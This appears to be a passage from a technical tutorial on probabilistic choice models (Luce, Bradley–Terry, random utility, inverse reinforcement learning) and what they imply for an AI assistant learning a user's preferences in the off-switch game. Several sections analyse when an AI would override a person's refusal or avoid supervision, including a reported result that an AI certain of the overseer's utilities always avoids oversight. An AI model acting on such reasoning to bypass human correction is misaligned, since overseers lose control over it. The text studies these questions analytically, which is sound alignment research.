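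This ambiguity matters little to an AI with a single action to propose. The probability that Alice prefers that action to switching the AI off is the total probability of the rankings that place the action higher, and the AI can estimate it directly from how often she chooses each. The ambiguity is a problem when the AI uses her choice on one question to predict her preference on another, as Rob had to when the hotels were full.

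### When the majority choice reveals the sign of U

A distribution over rankings contains no utilities, so the AI needs an assumption about errors to infer the sign of U from how often the overseer approves. One of the weakest such assumptions is due to the economist Charles Manski. Suppose the overseer approves an action when U + ε is at least zero, where ε is a random error with a median of zero, so it is as likely to raise her judgement as to lower it. Then U is at least zero exactly when she approves at least half the time, because she approves half the time at U = 0 and a higher U can only make approval more likely. *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator* (2011) credits this result to Manski's work of 1975.

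The errors can be larger for some actions than for others, and the analyst doesn't need to know their distribution. But the analyst learns less as a result. *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model* (2013) notes that the condition identifies preference parameters only up to scale, and shows only whether a choice probability is above or below one half. Halving the estimation error also takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods.

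*Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) spells out that when two options each have an error, the *difference* between the errors must have a median of zero. This holds if the errors are independent draws from the same distribution, since their difference is then symmetric around zero. It can fail if the two errors have differently shaped distributions, even when each has a median of zero.

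The condition also fails for an overseer who is biased towards the off switch. Suppose she approves only 30% of the actions that make no difference to her. If she approves another action 40% of the time, U is positive for that action, even though she usually rejects it. Manski extended the condition to such cases in 1988 by letting the threshold differ from one half. But the AI then has to learn the 30% from another source, because her choices about the action in question can't reveal it.

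An average error of zero is not enough either. Suppose an action is worth +10 to Alice with probability 0.4 and −1 with probability 0.6, and she chooses correctly each time. She rejects it 60% of the time, yet its average value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = +3.4. Deviations from this average have a mean of zero but a median of −4.4. An AI that followed the majority of her choices would conclude that the action is bad for her and shut itself down, losing an average of 3.4.

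If the stakes were reversed, to +1 and −10, Alice would approve just as often as before, but the action would be worth −5.6 on average. No amount of data on how often she approves would distinguish the two cases.

### Where the noise enters

To recover how much someone values things from their choices, economists usually choose a formula for utility, add an independent error to each option's utility and fit the resulting model. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018) shows that this method can go wrong in one of its most common uses, measuring attitudes to risk.

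Their example is a choice between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. They use a standard formula in which an amount m has utility m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), or log m when ω = 1. The parameter ω measures risk aversion. At ω = 0 only the average payoff matters, and higher values mean more caution. The table uses this formula with logistic noise at β = 1. The middle column gives the sure amount the person would value as highly as the gamble.

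| Risk aversion ω | What the gamble is worth | Chance of taking it over $5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 87% |
| 0.19 | $4.96 | 49% |
| 0.57 | $2.49 | 23% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 22% |
| 1 | $1.51 | 23% |
| 3 | $1.05 | 39% |

More cautious people take the gamble less often up to about ω = 0.75, as they should, but more often beyond that. Someone to whom the gamble is worth only $1.05 would still choose it over $5 nearly 40% of the time. This happens because the utility formula changes scale with ω while the noise stays the same size. The step from $1 to $5 is worth 4 units of utility at ω = 0 but less than half a unit at ω = 3, so the noise eventually outweighs it.

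If Rob sees Alice take the gamble 23% of the time, it can't tell whether her ω is 0.57 or 1. The difference could affect whether its next proposal is good for her. For example, if Rob suggests that she give up a sure $2 for the gamble, U is positive if ω is 0.57 and negative if ω is 1. Her choices from another menu would help Rob distinguish the two values, since the model predicts that she would take the gamble over $2 about 58% of the time if ω is 0.57 and 43% if ω is 1.

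Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the reversal occurs whenever one gamble is riskier than another and neither is better for everyone. The result holds for this formula and for the other standard one, with independent errors drawn from any one continuous distribution. For any such pair of gambles, the usual estimation method cannot produce an estimate of risk aversion above a certain ceiling, however cautious the person is, and raising the payoffs can lower that ceiling. They find the same flaw in models of patience, where it makes little practical difference.

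They fix this by putting the randomness into ω instead. On each occasion the person draws a level of risk aversion and chooses correctly for that level. In the example she takes the gamble whenever the draw falls below about 0.19, so a person with a higher typical ω always takes it less often. In data from an earlier experiment with 253 people, the average estimate of ω was 0.66 with additive noise and 0.75 with random risk aversion. Among the most cautious participants the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. Nobody knows the participants' true risk aversion, so the gap measures how much the estimate depends on where the noise enters. The reason to think the lower figures are wrong comes from the theory.

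Allowing each person a separate noise level doesn't solve the problem. In *Risk Aversion Reversals*, Sung and Wincelberg (2026) compare Anne, who has an ω of 0.8 and fairly steady judgement, with Bob, who has an ω of 0.3 and more noise. Offered $8 for sure or an even chance of $4 or $12, Anne takes the sure amount 60% of the time and Bob 57%. If all the amounts triple, the model predicts 62% for Anne and 65% for Bob, so Anne, the more cautious of the two, now gambles more often. They prove that with the two standard utility formulas, such reversals still occur however much noise differs between people, and even when it varies continuously from menu to menu. They recommend other formulas, such as a mixture of two standard ones.

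They also point to a weakness in random risk aversion. If one option is better at every level of risk aversion, a person in that model always chooses it. Real people sometimes choose the worse option, so researchers often add a small chance of a random mistake.

*Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) questions whether a more cautious person should always choose the safer gamble more often. That requirement assumes that the preference for the safer gamble grows stronger with risk aversion. But an extremely cautious person looks mainly at the worst outcome, so if two gambles share the same worst outcome, she is nearly indifferent between them and her choices should be nearly random. The objection is sound for such gambles, but it doesn't apply to the $5 example, where the worst outcomes are $1 and $5 and a very cautious person has strong reason to take the sure amount.

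### Randomness that is not error

Additive noise usually represents mistakes, whereas under random risk aversion every choice is right for the person's taste at that moment. Both can be random utility models, and how often people choose each option may not show which is correct. The difference can determine whether an AI should accept an override.

Suppose the AI knows that the action Alice approves 40% of the time is worth 3.4 to her on average. Her refusals are errors if the action is always worth 3.4, but they are correct if it is worth +10 on 40% of days and −1 on the rest, and she refuses only on the days when it is worth −1.

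| | Value of acting without asking | Value of deferring | Override value Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her refusals are errors | 3.4 | 0.4 × 3.4 = 1.36 | −2.04 |
| Her needs change from day to day | 3.4 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | +0.6 |

An AI that mistakes changing needs for error will therefore override a person who is right every time. The opposite mistake loses more here. The AI would lose 2.04 by deferring to someone whose refusals are errors, compared with 0.6 by failing to defer to someone whose needs change. If the person's needs do change, though, the AI doesn't have to know the stakes. With +1 and −10 in place of +10 and −1, Δ is still positive, at 0.4.

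Changing needs support deference only if they last as long as the action's effects. Suppose Rob asks in March about a hotel for September, and Alice's mood in March is unrelated to her mood in September. She still approves 40% of the time, but her answer carries no information about what the hotel will be worth to her. Deferring is then worth 1.36, the same as if she were making mistakes.

The variation may also lie between people. If 40% of an AI's users gain 10 from an action and the rest lose 1, asking each user is again worth 0.6 more per person than taking the action for everyone. A vote would be much worse, because the majority would reject the action for everyone and forfeit the average gain of 3.4.

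Following one person over time rules out differences between people as the cause of inconsistent choices. Repeating a question within minutes also rules out needs that change over weeks. People still reverse themselves that quickly. Much of this is probably error, and other evidence, such as how long a person takes to decide, may help to confirm it. But a person can also reverse a choice because neither option is better for her.

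### Options the person cannot compare

Benavoli and colleagues examine this possibility in their paper of December 2025. Suppose Alice cares about comfort and about saving money, and has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If someone forces her to choose, she settles on a weight for the occasion. Let the hotel be better than the guesthouse by d₁ on comfort and by d₂ on cost, where a negative number means worse. With weight w on comfort, she picks the hotel if

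w·d₁ + (1 − w)·d₂ > 0.

If w varies around an average t with a small standard deviation v, the probability that she picks the hotel is approximately

Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (v·|d₁ − d₂|) ),

where Φ is again the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. This has the same form as Gaussian noise, so to an observer Alice looks like someone who makes mistakes. Say the hotel is better by 4 on comfort and worse by 3 on cost, with t = 0.5 and v = 0.1. She then picks it about 76% of the time and reverses herself on the rest. If it were better on both counts she would pick it every time, whatever the weight.

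The apparent noise level is v·|d₁ − d₂|, which is largest when one option is much better on one attribute and much worse on the other. Unlike ordinary noise, which produces reversals mainly when little is at stake, this kind can produce them when a lot is at stake. A small improvement to one option can therefore help to distinguish the two kinds of noise. Suppose the hotel is better by 40 on comfort and worse by 40 on cost, and Alice picks it half the time. Improving it by 1 on both raises its share only to about 55%. If she were indifferent, with a constant Gaussian noise level of 0.7, an improvement of 1 would raise its share to 92%.

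In this model, the majority choice still reveals the sign of the difference at the average weight, because w is about as likely to fall above its average as below it. But it isn't obvious that the average weight should count more than any other. Benavoli and colleagues describe t as the weight Alice intends to use. If so, her departures from it are a kind of error after all, and an AI could reasonably discount them. Their claim that she is fully rational is more convincing if no weight is correct, in which case a refusal that follows from an unusual weight is as valid as any other.

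They conclude that an AI certain of the overseer's utilities will always avoid the supervision of a person whose forced choices look like errors, because it never gains by deferring to someone who errs. For the same reason, they call the current way of training AI systems on human comparisons "flawed from the start". But an AI that is uncertain of the overseer's utilities would still defer sometimes, though less often than it should. Rob could reduce that mistake by using choices where one option is better in every respect to estimate how often Alice errs.

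Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that they cannot compare two options, and having the AI learn several utilities instead of one. They prove that deferring to a person who makes no errors is then never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better for her on every utility. This is weaker than the original guarantee, under which deferring was always a best choice. Suppose booking the hotel would leave Alice 4 better off on comfort and 3 worse off on cost than no booking, and she refuses any proposal that isn't better on both counts. Deferring then leads to no booking, and neither this nor booking without asking dominates the other. The theorem therefore gives Rob no reason to book against her refusal, but it doesn't require Rob to ask her first. In such cases Benavoli and colleagues have the AI take no action, which protects Alice's control only because they built that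 default into the AI.

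## The Luce and Boltzmann models

A random utility model doesn't specify the distribution of rankings, so Rob can't use it to measure how much Alice prefers one option to another. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a much stricter model in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. It assigns each option a single number, and these numbers determine the choice probabilities on every menu. Much reward inference in AI uses some version of Luce's model.

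### Luce's choice axiom

Luce's axiom is about choosing in stages. If menu B is part of menu A and x is in B, then

P(x | A) = P(x | B) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability that the choice from A falls somewhere in B. Suppose Alice chooses some kind of lodging, rather than no booking, 96% of the time, and picks the hotel 88% of the time when the guesthouse is the only alternative. The axiom then requires her to pick the hotel from the full menu 0.96 × 0.88 = 84% of the time.

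Luce also assumed that each option in a pair has some chance of being chosen. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) restates the axiom as the condition that the odds of x against y are the same whatever else is on the menu. This condition follows from applying the axiom to x and to y with B = {x, y} and dividing one equation by the other, because the factor P(B | A) cancels.

The formula follows quickly. Pick any option r as a reference, and let v(x) be the odds of x against r when only those two are on offer. Since other options don't affect the odds, x beats y on every menu with odds v(x)/v(y). The probabilities on a menu are therefore proportional to v, and they have to add up to 1, so P(x | A) is v(x) divided by the sum of v over the menu. Every v is positive, so we can write it as exp(u(x)/β):

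P(x | A) = exp(u(x)/β) / Σ exp(u(y)/β).

The axiom gives only v. It is a further assumption that u = β log v is the person's utility. AI researchers call the formula with this assumption the *Boltzmann model*. When the two options are an action worth U and a switch-off worth 0, the model gives the action a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), which is the probability that the logistic overseer in the off-switch game approves it.

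### Gumbel errors and language models

The same formula comes from adding errors to utilities. Suppose each option's utility receives its own independent error, equal to β times a draw from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with density exp(−ε − e^(−ε)). The person takes the option with the highest total. Option x wins with a draw of ε if every other option y has a draw below ε + (u(x) − u(y))/β. Multiplying those probabilities together and averaging over ε gives

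P(x | A) = ∫ e^(−ε) exp(−S·e^(−ε)) dε = 1/S, where S = Σ exp((u(y) − u(x))/β),

which is Luce's formula again. Luce's model is therefore a random utility model. The difference between two Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution, as Rodríguez notes in lecture notes on the subject, hence the name "logistic noise". The economist Daniel McFadden made the formula a standard tool for estimating utilities from data, beginning with *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972).

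For menus of two, statisticians call the Luce model the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use it to train language models. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a *reward model*, which scores every response, to make the observed picks as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. Further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The formula usually omits β, so the scores are in units of the annotators' noise level.

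### What the probabilities fix

Dividing the formula for x by the formula for y cancels the sum and leaves

u(x) − u(y) = β × log[P(x | A)/P(y | A)].

Choice probabilities therefore determine every utility difference divided by β. They determine nothing else, because P(x | A) = 1/S and S contains only these scaled differences. Adding 100 to every utility, or doubling both β and every utility, changes no probability on any menu.

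If Alice picks the hotel over the guesthouse 88% of the time, the odds are 7.3 to 1. The logarithm of 7.3 is 2, so the hotel is better by 2β. That could be 2 units of utility with β = 1 or 20 units with β = 10. (Whether an AI needs to know which in order to defer is a separate matter.)

The freedom to add a constant means Rob can't work out U from choices between lodgings alone. If it has only seen Alice choose between the hotel and the guesthouse, both could be much better than no booking or much worse. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives the general requirement that comparisons must link all the options, directly or through a chain, and the analyst must fix a zero point. Rob can link the hotel to no booking through the guesthouse. If Alice picks the guesthouse over no booking 73% of the time, the guesthouse is better by β, so the hotel must be better than no booking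 by 3β.

Rob can also use this to check the model. If the model is right, Alice should pick the hotel over no booking 95% of the time, and her choices from the full menu should split 84%, 11% and 4%. The check on pairs is weak, though, because with Gaussian errors the same 88% and 73% would imply 96% instead of 95%, and Rob would need well over a thousand choices to notice the difference.

### Why errors help

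Rob can measure the strength of Alice's preference only because she sometimes picks the guesthouse. Too much noise makes this harder, though, because it takes a great many choices to tell 51% from 50%. An observer who knows β can estimate the difference from n choices with a standard error of β/√(np(1 − p)), where p is the probability of picking the better option. This error is smallest relative to the difference when the difference is about 2.4β and the person picks the better option about 92% of the time. A hundred choices then give a standard error of about 15% of the difference. At a difference of 6β, the person errs about once in 400 choices, so a hundred choices would probably contain no errors.

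Halpern and colleagues report that in many prominent training efforts, developers discard this information by reducing the annotators' votes on each pair to a majority verdict before fitting the reward model. A response that wins 88 votes to 12 then counts the same as one that wins 55 to 45.

### Red buses and blue buses

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out a problem with constant odds. Suppose Alice goes to work by car half the time and by blue bus the other half. The bus company adds a red bus that differs only in colour, which she doesn't care about. In *Debreu's choice model*, as one would expect, the car keeps its share and the blue bus loses half of its share to the red one.

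| | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the red bus | 50% | 50% | – |
| After, by Luce's formula | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After, if Alice ignores colour | 50% | 25% | 25% |

In the last row, the odds of the car against the blue bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, who use a train instead of a car, note that no Luce model can approximate this behaviour. A random utility model can, if Alice ranks the car first half the time and last the other half. Luce models fail here because they treat the errors for the two buses as independent, when whatever makes Alice feel like taking a bus applies to both.

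An AI that fits Luce's formula to the last row would infer that Alice values the car 0.7β more than either bus. With ten colours of bus, it would infer a difference of 2.3β, even though she is indifferent in both cases.

Near-duplicates are everywhere when the options are movements. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, study robots that learn from the paths people choose. Almost any path has close neighbours, and some have many more than others. Bobu and colleagues divide each option's weight by its total similarity to everything on the menu, itself included:

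P(x | A) ∝ exp(u(x)/β) / Σ s(x, y),

where s is 1 for identical options and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. For the buses, each total is 2 and the car's is 1, which gives the 50%, 25% and 25% of the last row. If the buses were only half alike, with s = 0.5, the car's share would be 43%.

Bobu and colleagues tested the correction on 77 people, who chose a route around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of them would go left, the corrected model predicted 47.5%, and 41% did. This is strong evidence against the Boltzmann model but weaker evidence for the full correction, because only 37 people saw the extra routes and a partial correction would fit their choices about as well.

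The correction also needs a measure of similarity. For their robot experiments, Bobu and colleagues set how quickly s falls with distance from the spread of the available paths, not from people's judgments of which paths are alike. The problem disappears when there are only two options, because similarity is symmetric. Language models learn from pairs, but duplicates still affect them in another way when many people's comparisons are fitted together.

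### Behaviour over several steps

When a person makes a sequence of choices, each choice also affects what they can do later. Researchers describe this with states, actions, a reward for each step, and a *discount factor* γ, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward a person can expect after taking action a in state s. A person with a *Boltzmann policy* chooses a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β), which is Luce's formula applied to these expected totals.

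The policy determines the differences between totals in each state, but not how a total divides into reward now and reward later. Suppose Alice walks from the station to her hotel in two steps, either through a park or along a main road. The table gives two reward functions she might have.

| | Into the park | Park to hotel | Onto the road | Road to hotel | Park's advantage, γ = 0.9 | Park's advantage, γ = 0.5 |
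|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Function 2 | 10 | −6 | 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 3.5 |

Alice mildly likes both parts of the park route under the first function, while under the second she loves entering the park and hates leaving it. If γ = 0.9 and β = 1, she takes the park route 67% of the time under both functions.

The two functions differ by *potential shaping*, which assigns each state a number Φ (zero for final states, any value for the others) and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Here Φ is 10 for the park and 0 elsewhere, which adds 9 for entering the park and subtracts 10 for leaving it. Along any path, all the additions cancel except the initial −Φ(current state), which is the same for every action and so doesn't affect the choices.

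When an action has uncertain results, redistributing reward among them also leaves choices unchanged if the average stays the same. Suppose the hotel assigns rooms by coin toss. Alice's reward might be 10 for a sea view and 0 for a back room, or the reverse. Both average 5, and only the average affects whether she books. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a known β, shaping and this kind of redistribution, alone or combined, are the only changes to a reward function that leave a Boltzmann policy unchanged.

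This ambiguity is harmless if the AI plans in the same environment with the same discount factor, but not if the environment changes. If the hotel starts giving 90% of guests a sea view, booking is worth 9 under one reward function and 1 under the other. Skalse and colleagues show that wherever a new environment changes the probabilities of an action's results, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly could assign that action any expected reward.

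Shaping also matters in the off-switch game. Because it changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Rob can't learn from Alice's choices among ways of carrying on whether carrying on is better than being switched off. To learn that, Rob has to see her make choices in which switching it off is one of the options.

### A second environment or discount factor

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers. They use a close relative of the Boltzmann policy, in which the person also places some value on varying their actions.

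A second set of observations can provably supply the missing numbers if the rewards are the same but the discount factor or the environment differs. At γ = 0.5, Alice would take the park on her walk 38% of the time with the first reward function and 97% with the second. In general, the two sets of observations determine the rewards up to a constant if the settings differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains how this can fail. One shaping in the first setting and another in the second may produce the same altered rewards, and then neither set of observations can rule them out. If the settings are nearly alike, small errors in estimating behaviour can become large errors in the rewards.

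The theorem is hard to apply to people. Skalse and Abate point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that Cao and colleagues assume a reward depends on the state and the action but not on the result. If Alice cares about the view, changing her chance of a sea view changes the average reward for booking, so the two environments no longer have the same rewards. Changing only the discount factor avoids this, but a researcher can't set how patient Alice is. Behavioural research also suggests that people don't discount by a constant factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) finds that a modified form of shaping leaves the same kind of ambiguity for people who discount in other ways and anticipate their own changes of mind.

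### When many people supply the comparisons

Companies that train language models pool comparisons from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as who made the choice or what instructions they had. It proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks options by *Borda count*, which is each option's average win rate against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a score that can be set separately for each option.

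Suppose 60% of travellers rank the hotel first, then the guesthouse, then the hostel. The other 40% rank the guesthouse first, then the hostel, then the hotel.

| | Wins against hotel | Wins against guesthouse | Wins against hostel | Borda count | Fitted score, in units of β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Guesthouse | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Hostel | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

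The guesthouse comes first, even though most people prefer the hotel to it. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the fitted scores rank options by Borda count. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. An option's predicted rate rises with its score, so a higher Borda count means a higher score. The predicted rate for a single pair can still differ from the actual one. These scores imply that the guesthouse beats the hotel 58% of the time, when it really wins 40%.

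Average utility can't be worked out from the same table. Suppose the majority value their first, second and third choices at 10, 1 and 0, and the minority value the guesthouse at 2, the hostel at 1 and the hotel at 0. The hotel then has the highest average, at 6. If the majority's values are instead 2, 1 and 0 and the minority's are 10, 9 and 0, the hotel has the lowest average, at 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many there are.

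They also find that the fit does get that order right when hidden context shifts each option's utility by an independent draw from the same distribution, provided that distribution meets a mild technical condition. This is a reasonable description of momentary lapses, but not of groups that want different things.

Duplicates matter because a Borda count depends on which options are in the comparison. If the travellers could choose among four nearly identical hotels, and split evenly between any two of them, each hotel would have a count of 54% and the guesthouse 52%. The hotels would rank first, though nobody's preferences had changed. A language model can easily produce four paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight in the fit to responses that closely resemble many others. Like the correction for buses, it requires someone to decide which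 responses count as similar.

People can also exploit the count. If the hotel's supporters falsely claimed to prefer the hostel to the guesthouse, the guesthouse's count would fall to 40% and the hotel would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for effects of hidden context in a set of comparisons published by Anthropic. Annotators had judged some pairs of responses on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, but the reward model was trained without labels showing which. They tested the fitted scores on prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Scores fitted to the helpfulness data rated the harmful answer higher on 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for scores fitted to the harmlessness data and 25% for scores fitted to both. They then fitted a range of possible scores to each response and compared responses by the low end of their ranges. This cut the rate from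 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

### How noise and repetition bring back average utility

Those impossibility examples involve people who never err. Errors also help, to a limited extent, when the choices come from a group. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention a grant for low-income families. If the information is worth 10 to the 20% of students who need it and −1 to everyone else, its average value is 1.2. The table shows how often students would choose to see it if they all had the same logistic noise.

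| Noise level β | Share choosing to see the information |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 53% |

When noise is low, the 80% outvote the 20%. When noise is high, choice probabilities rise almost linearly with utility, so strong preferences count for more. The majority then picks the option with the higher average utility, but only narrowly, so detecting that majority takes more data.

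*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds how much average utility can be lost when noise is low. It assumes that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person makes one comparison. For any training method, when β is small, the best achievable average utility can be about 1/(2β) times what the method attains, which is ten times at β = 0.05. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to win comparisons against rival models instead of maximising a score, and its worst case is no worse than this. For a Bradley–Terry reward model, the worst-case factor is at least about twice as large.

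Asking each person more than once changes the picture, because repeated answers show how strongly that person feels. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δu, where Δu is the smallest gap in average utility that the ranking must get right. One of their methods is simple enough to do by hand. If a person picks the first option W times out of d, estimate the difference as

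β(H(W) − H(d − W)), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

Four picks out of five give an estimate of 1.08β, and five out of five give 2.28β, where the usual log-odds formula would give infinity. The estimate's average error shrinks exponentially as d grows. A more obvious method fits each person's utilities separately and forces them into the permitted range, but it can require a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δu².

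Few datasets contain such repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that one release from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of model responses, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Their theorem also requires β to be known and each repeat to be independent. Someone who remembers their first answer will probably give it again, in which case the repeats add no information. An assistant like Rob is better placed because it can watch the same person make many separate choices.

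### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a Bradley–Terry fit always converges to the closest match that any set of scores can provide. The measure of closeness weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the ranking can depend on which comparisons the developer collects. If nearly all the travellers' comparisons were between the hotel and the guesthouse, the fit would put the hotel first.

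The Bradley–Terry model can fit a dataset perfectly even if its scores don't measure anyone's strength of preference. Pukdee and colleagues consider datasets in which a developer draws the preferred response from a "good" source and the rejected one independently from a "bad" source. The model then fits exactly, and a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good source to its probability under the bad one. No person chose between the responses, so there are no errors in choice from which to infer how much better one response is than another.

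The choice frequencies alone are enough to test the Bradley–Terry model. Under the model, log odds add up along a chain, as they did from the hotel to the guesthouse to no booking, so they must sum to zero around any loop. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that some set of scores fits the frequencies exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop.

Xing applied it to Chatbot Arena votes, using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. About 4.2% of the variation in log odds went around loops, which no scores could represent. Sampling error alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time, so the model is wrong for these votes, but not by much. The votes come from many users with many different prompts, and pooling them could produce loops even if each user's choices followed the formula.

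Another possible cause is that some differences are harder to notice than others. Xing gives an example with three responses worth 2, 1 and 0. Annotators easily see that the second is better than the third, and choose it 88% of the time. The best response's advantages are harder to spot, so they choose it over each of the others only 60% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but the fit ranks the second response highest because its average win rate is 64%, while the best response's is 60%.

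A near-even split can therefore mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way few people notice. Comparisons alone can't distinguish these cases. Xing proves that, whatever values we assign to the responses, some combination of attention and habit would produce exactly the observed frequencies.

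## People who do not consider every option

An option can be much better than its share of choices suggests when few people notice what makes it good. People also overlook some options entirely. Someone who takes the best hotel on the first page of search results may never see a better one on the second page. The options on a menu that a person notices form their *consideration set*, a term from marketing research.

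When a person considers every option, their choice is evidence about all of them. If Alice picks the guesthouse, an AI that assumes she considered every option will lower its estimate of how much she likes the hotel, even if she never saw the hotel. But an AI that allows for every possible pattern of inattention can't learn anything from her choice, since she may have noticed only the guesthouse. To recover preferences, it needs some assumption about what people notice.

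### What a reversal reveals

In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) make the weak assumption that removing an option a person hasn't noticed doesn't change which options they notice. In symbols, if Γ(S) is the consideration set on menu S and x is not in Γ(S), then Γ(S without x) = Γ(S). The paper calls Γ an *attention filter* if it has this property.

Someone who doesn't know that an option exists can't react when it disappears. The assumption also holds for someone who decides rationally which options to consider, and for someone who follows a rule of thumb, such as considering only the cheapest, the safest and the most fuel-efficient car.

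Suppose a person chooses x from a menu, but chooses something else when y is removed. She must have noticed y, because otherwise her consideration set, and so her choice, would have stayed the same. She considered y and still chose x, so she prefers x to y.

Say Alice makes these choices every time:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| Hotel, guesthouse, hostel | Hotel |
| Hotel, guesthouse | Hotel |
| Guesthouse, hostel | Guesthouse |
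| Hotel, hostel | Hostel |

No ranking fits these choices if she considers every option, because her choices from the three pairs form a cycle. Removing the guesthouse from the full menu changes her choice from the hotel to the hostel, so she must have considered the guesthouse and preferred the hotel. The hostel could come anywhere in her ranking. She may like it best but overlook it whenever the guesthouse is available, or she may like it least and choose it over the hotel only because she overlooks the hotel when the guesthouse is missing.

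Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the only preferences we can infer are those that follow from such reversals, either directly or by transitivity. The choices fit the model exactly when these preferences contain no cycle.

They also show that a simpler rule can be badly misleading. In their example, a supermarket customer visits only the first aisle, which holds two products. She likes t best, then x, then z, then y. The shop always puts y and z in the first aisle when it has them, x and y are too bulky to share an aisle, and t goes there only if there is space left. She never buys x when y is in stock, and she buys y when only x and y are available, so it looks as if she prefers y to x.

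With all four products in stock, however, she buys z. If y is out of stock she buys x, and if y and z are both out of stock she buys t. The first reversal reveals that she prefers z to y, and the second reveals that she prefers x to z, so she prefers x to y after all.

If a person's choices never reverse, they reveal none of her preferences under this model, because she might see every option or notice only the one she takes. A good fit is also weak evidence that a person overlooked anything, because many other models of choice can be rewritten as special cases of this one, as Carpentiere and Petralia (2025) show in *Limited attention and models of choice*.

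### Noticing options at random

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, let attention vary from one occasion to the next. A person notices each option a with a fixed probability γ(a), independently of the others, and takes the best option she notices. If she notices none, she ends up with a default, such as walking out of the shop. She therefore chooses a when she notices it and misses everything better:

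P(a | A) = γ(a) × Π (1 − γ(b)),

where the product runs over every b on menu A that she prefers to a.

Suppose Alice prefers hotel A to hotel B, but A is on the second page of results and she notices it only 30% of the time. She notices B 90% of the time. When both are available, she chooses A 30% of the time and B 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the time. The other 7% of the time, she notices neither and books nothing.

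| Menu | A | B | No booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30% | 63% | 7% |
| B only | – | 90% | 10% |
| A only | 30% | – | 70% |

An AI that applied Luce's formula to the first row would rank B above A by 0.74β. The second row would even give this ranking some support, because the formula correctly predicts that B's share will rise to 63/70, or 90%, when A is removed. The AI could detect its mistake from the third row, where A's share stays at 30% when B is removed, although the formula predicts a rise to 30/37, or 81%.

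Alice takes A whenever she notices it, so removing B doesn't change A's share. She takes B only when she doesn't notice A, so removing A raises B's share. In this model, the better of two options is always the one whose share doesn't change when the other is removed.

We can calculate how often Alice notices each hotel from how often she chooses the default, booking nothing, without knowing which hotel she prefers. When only B is on the menu, she books nothing 10% of the time. Adding A cuts this to 7%, so she must miss A 70% of the time. When only A is on the menu, she books nothing 70% of the time. Adding B cuts this to 7%, so she must miss B 10% of the time.

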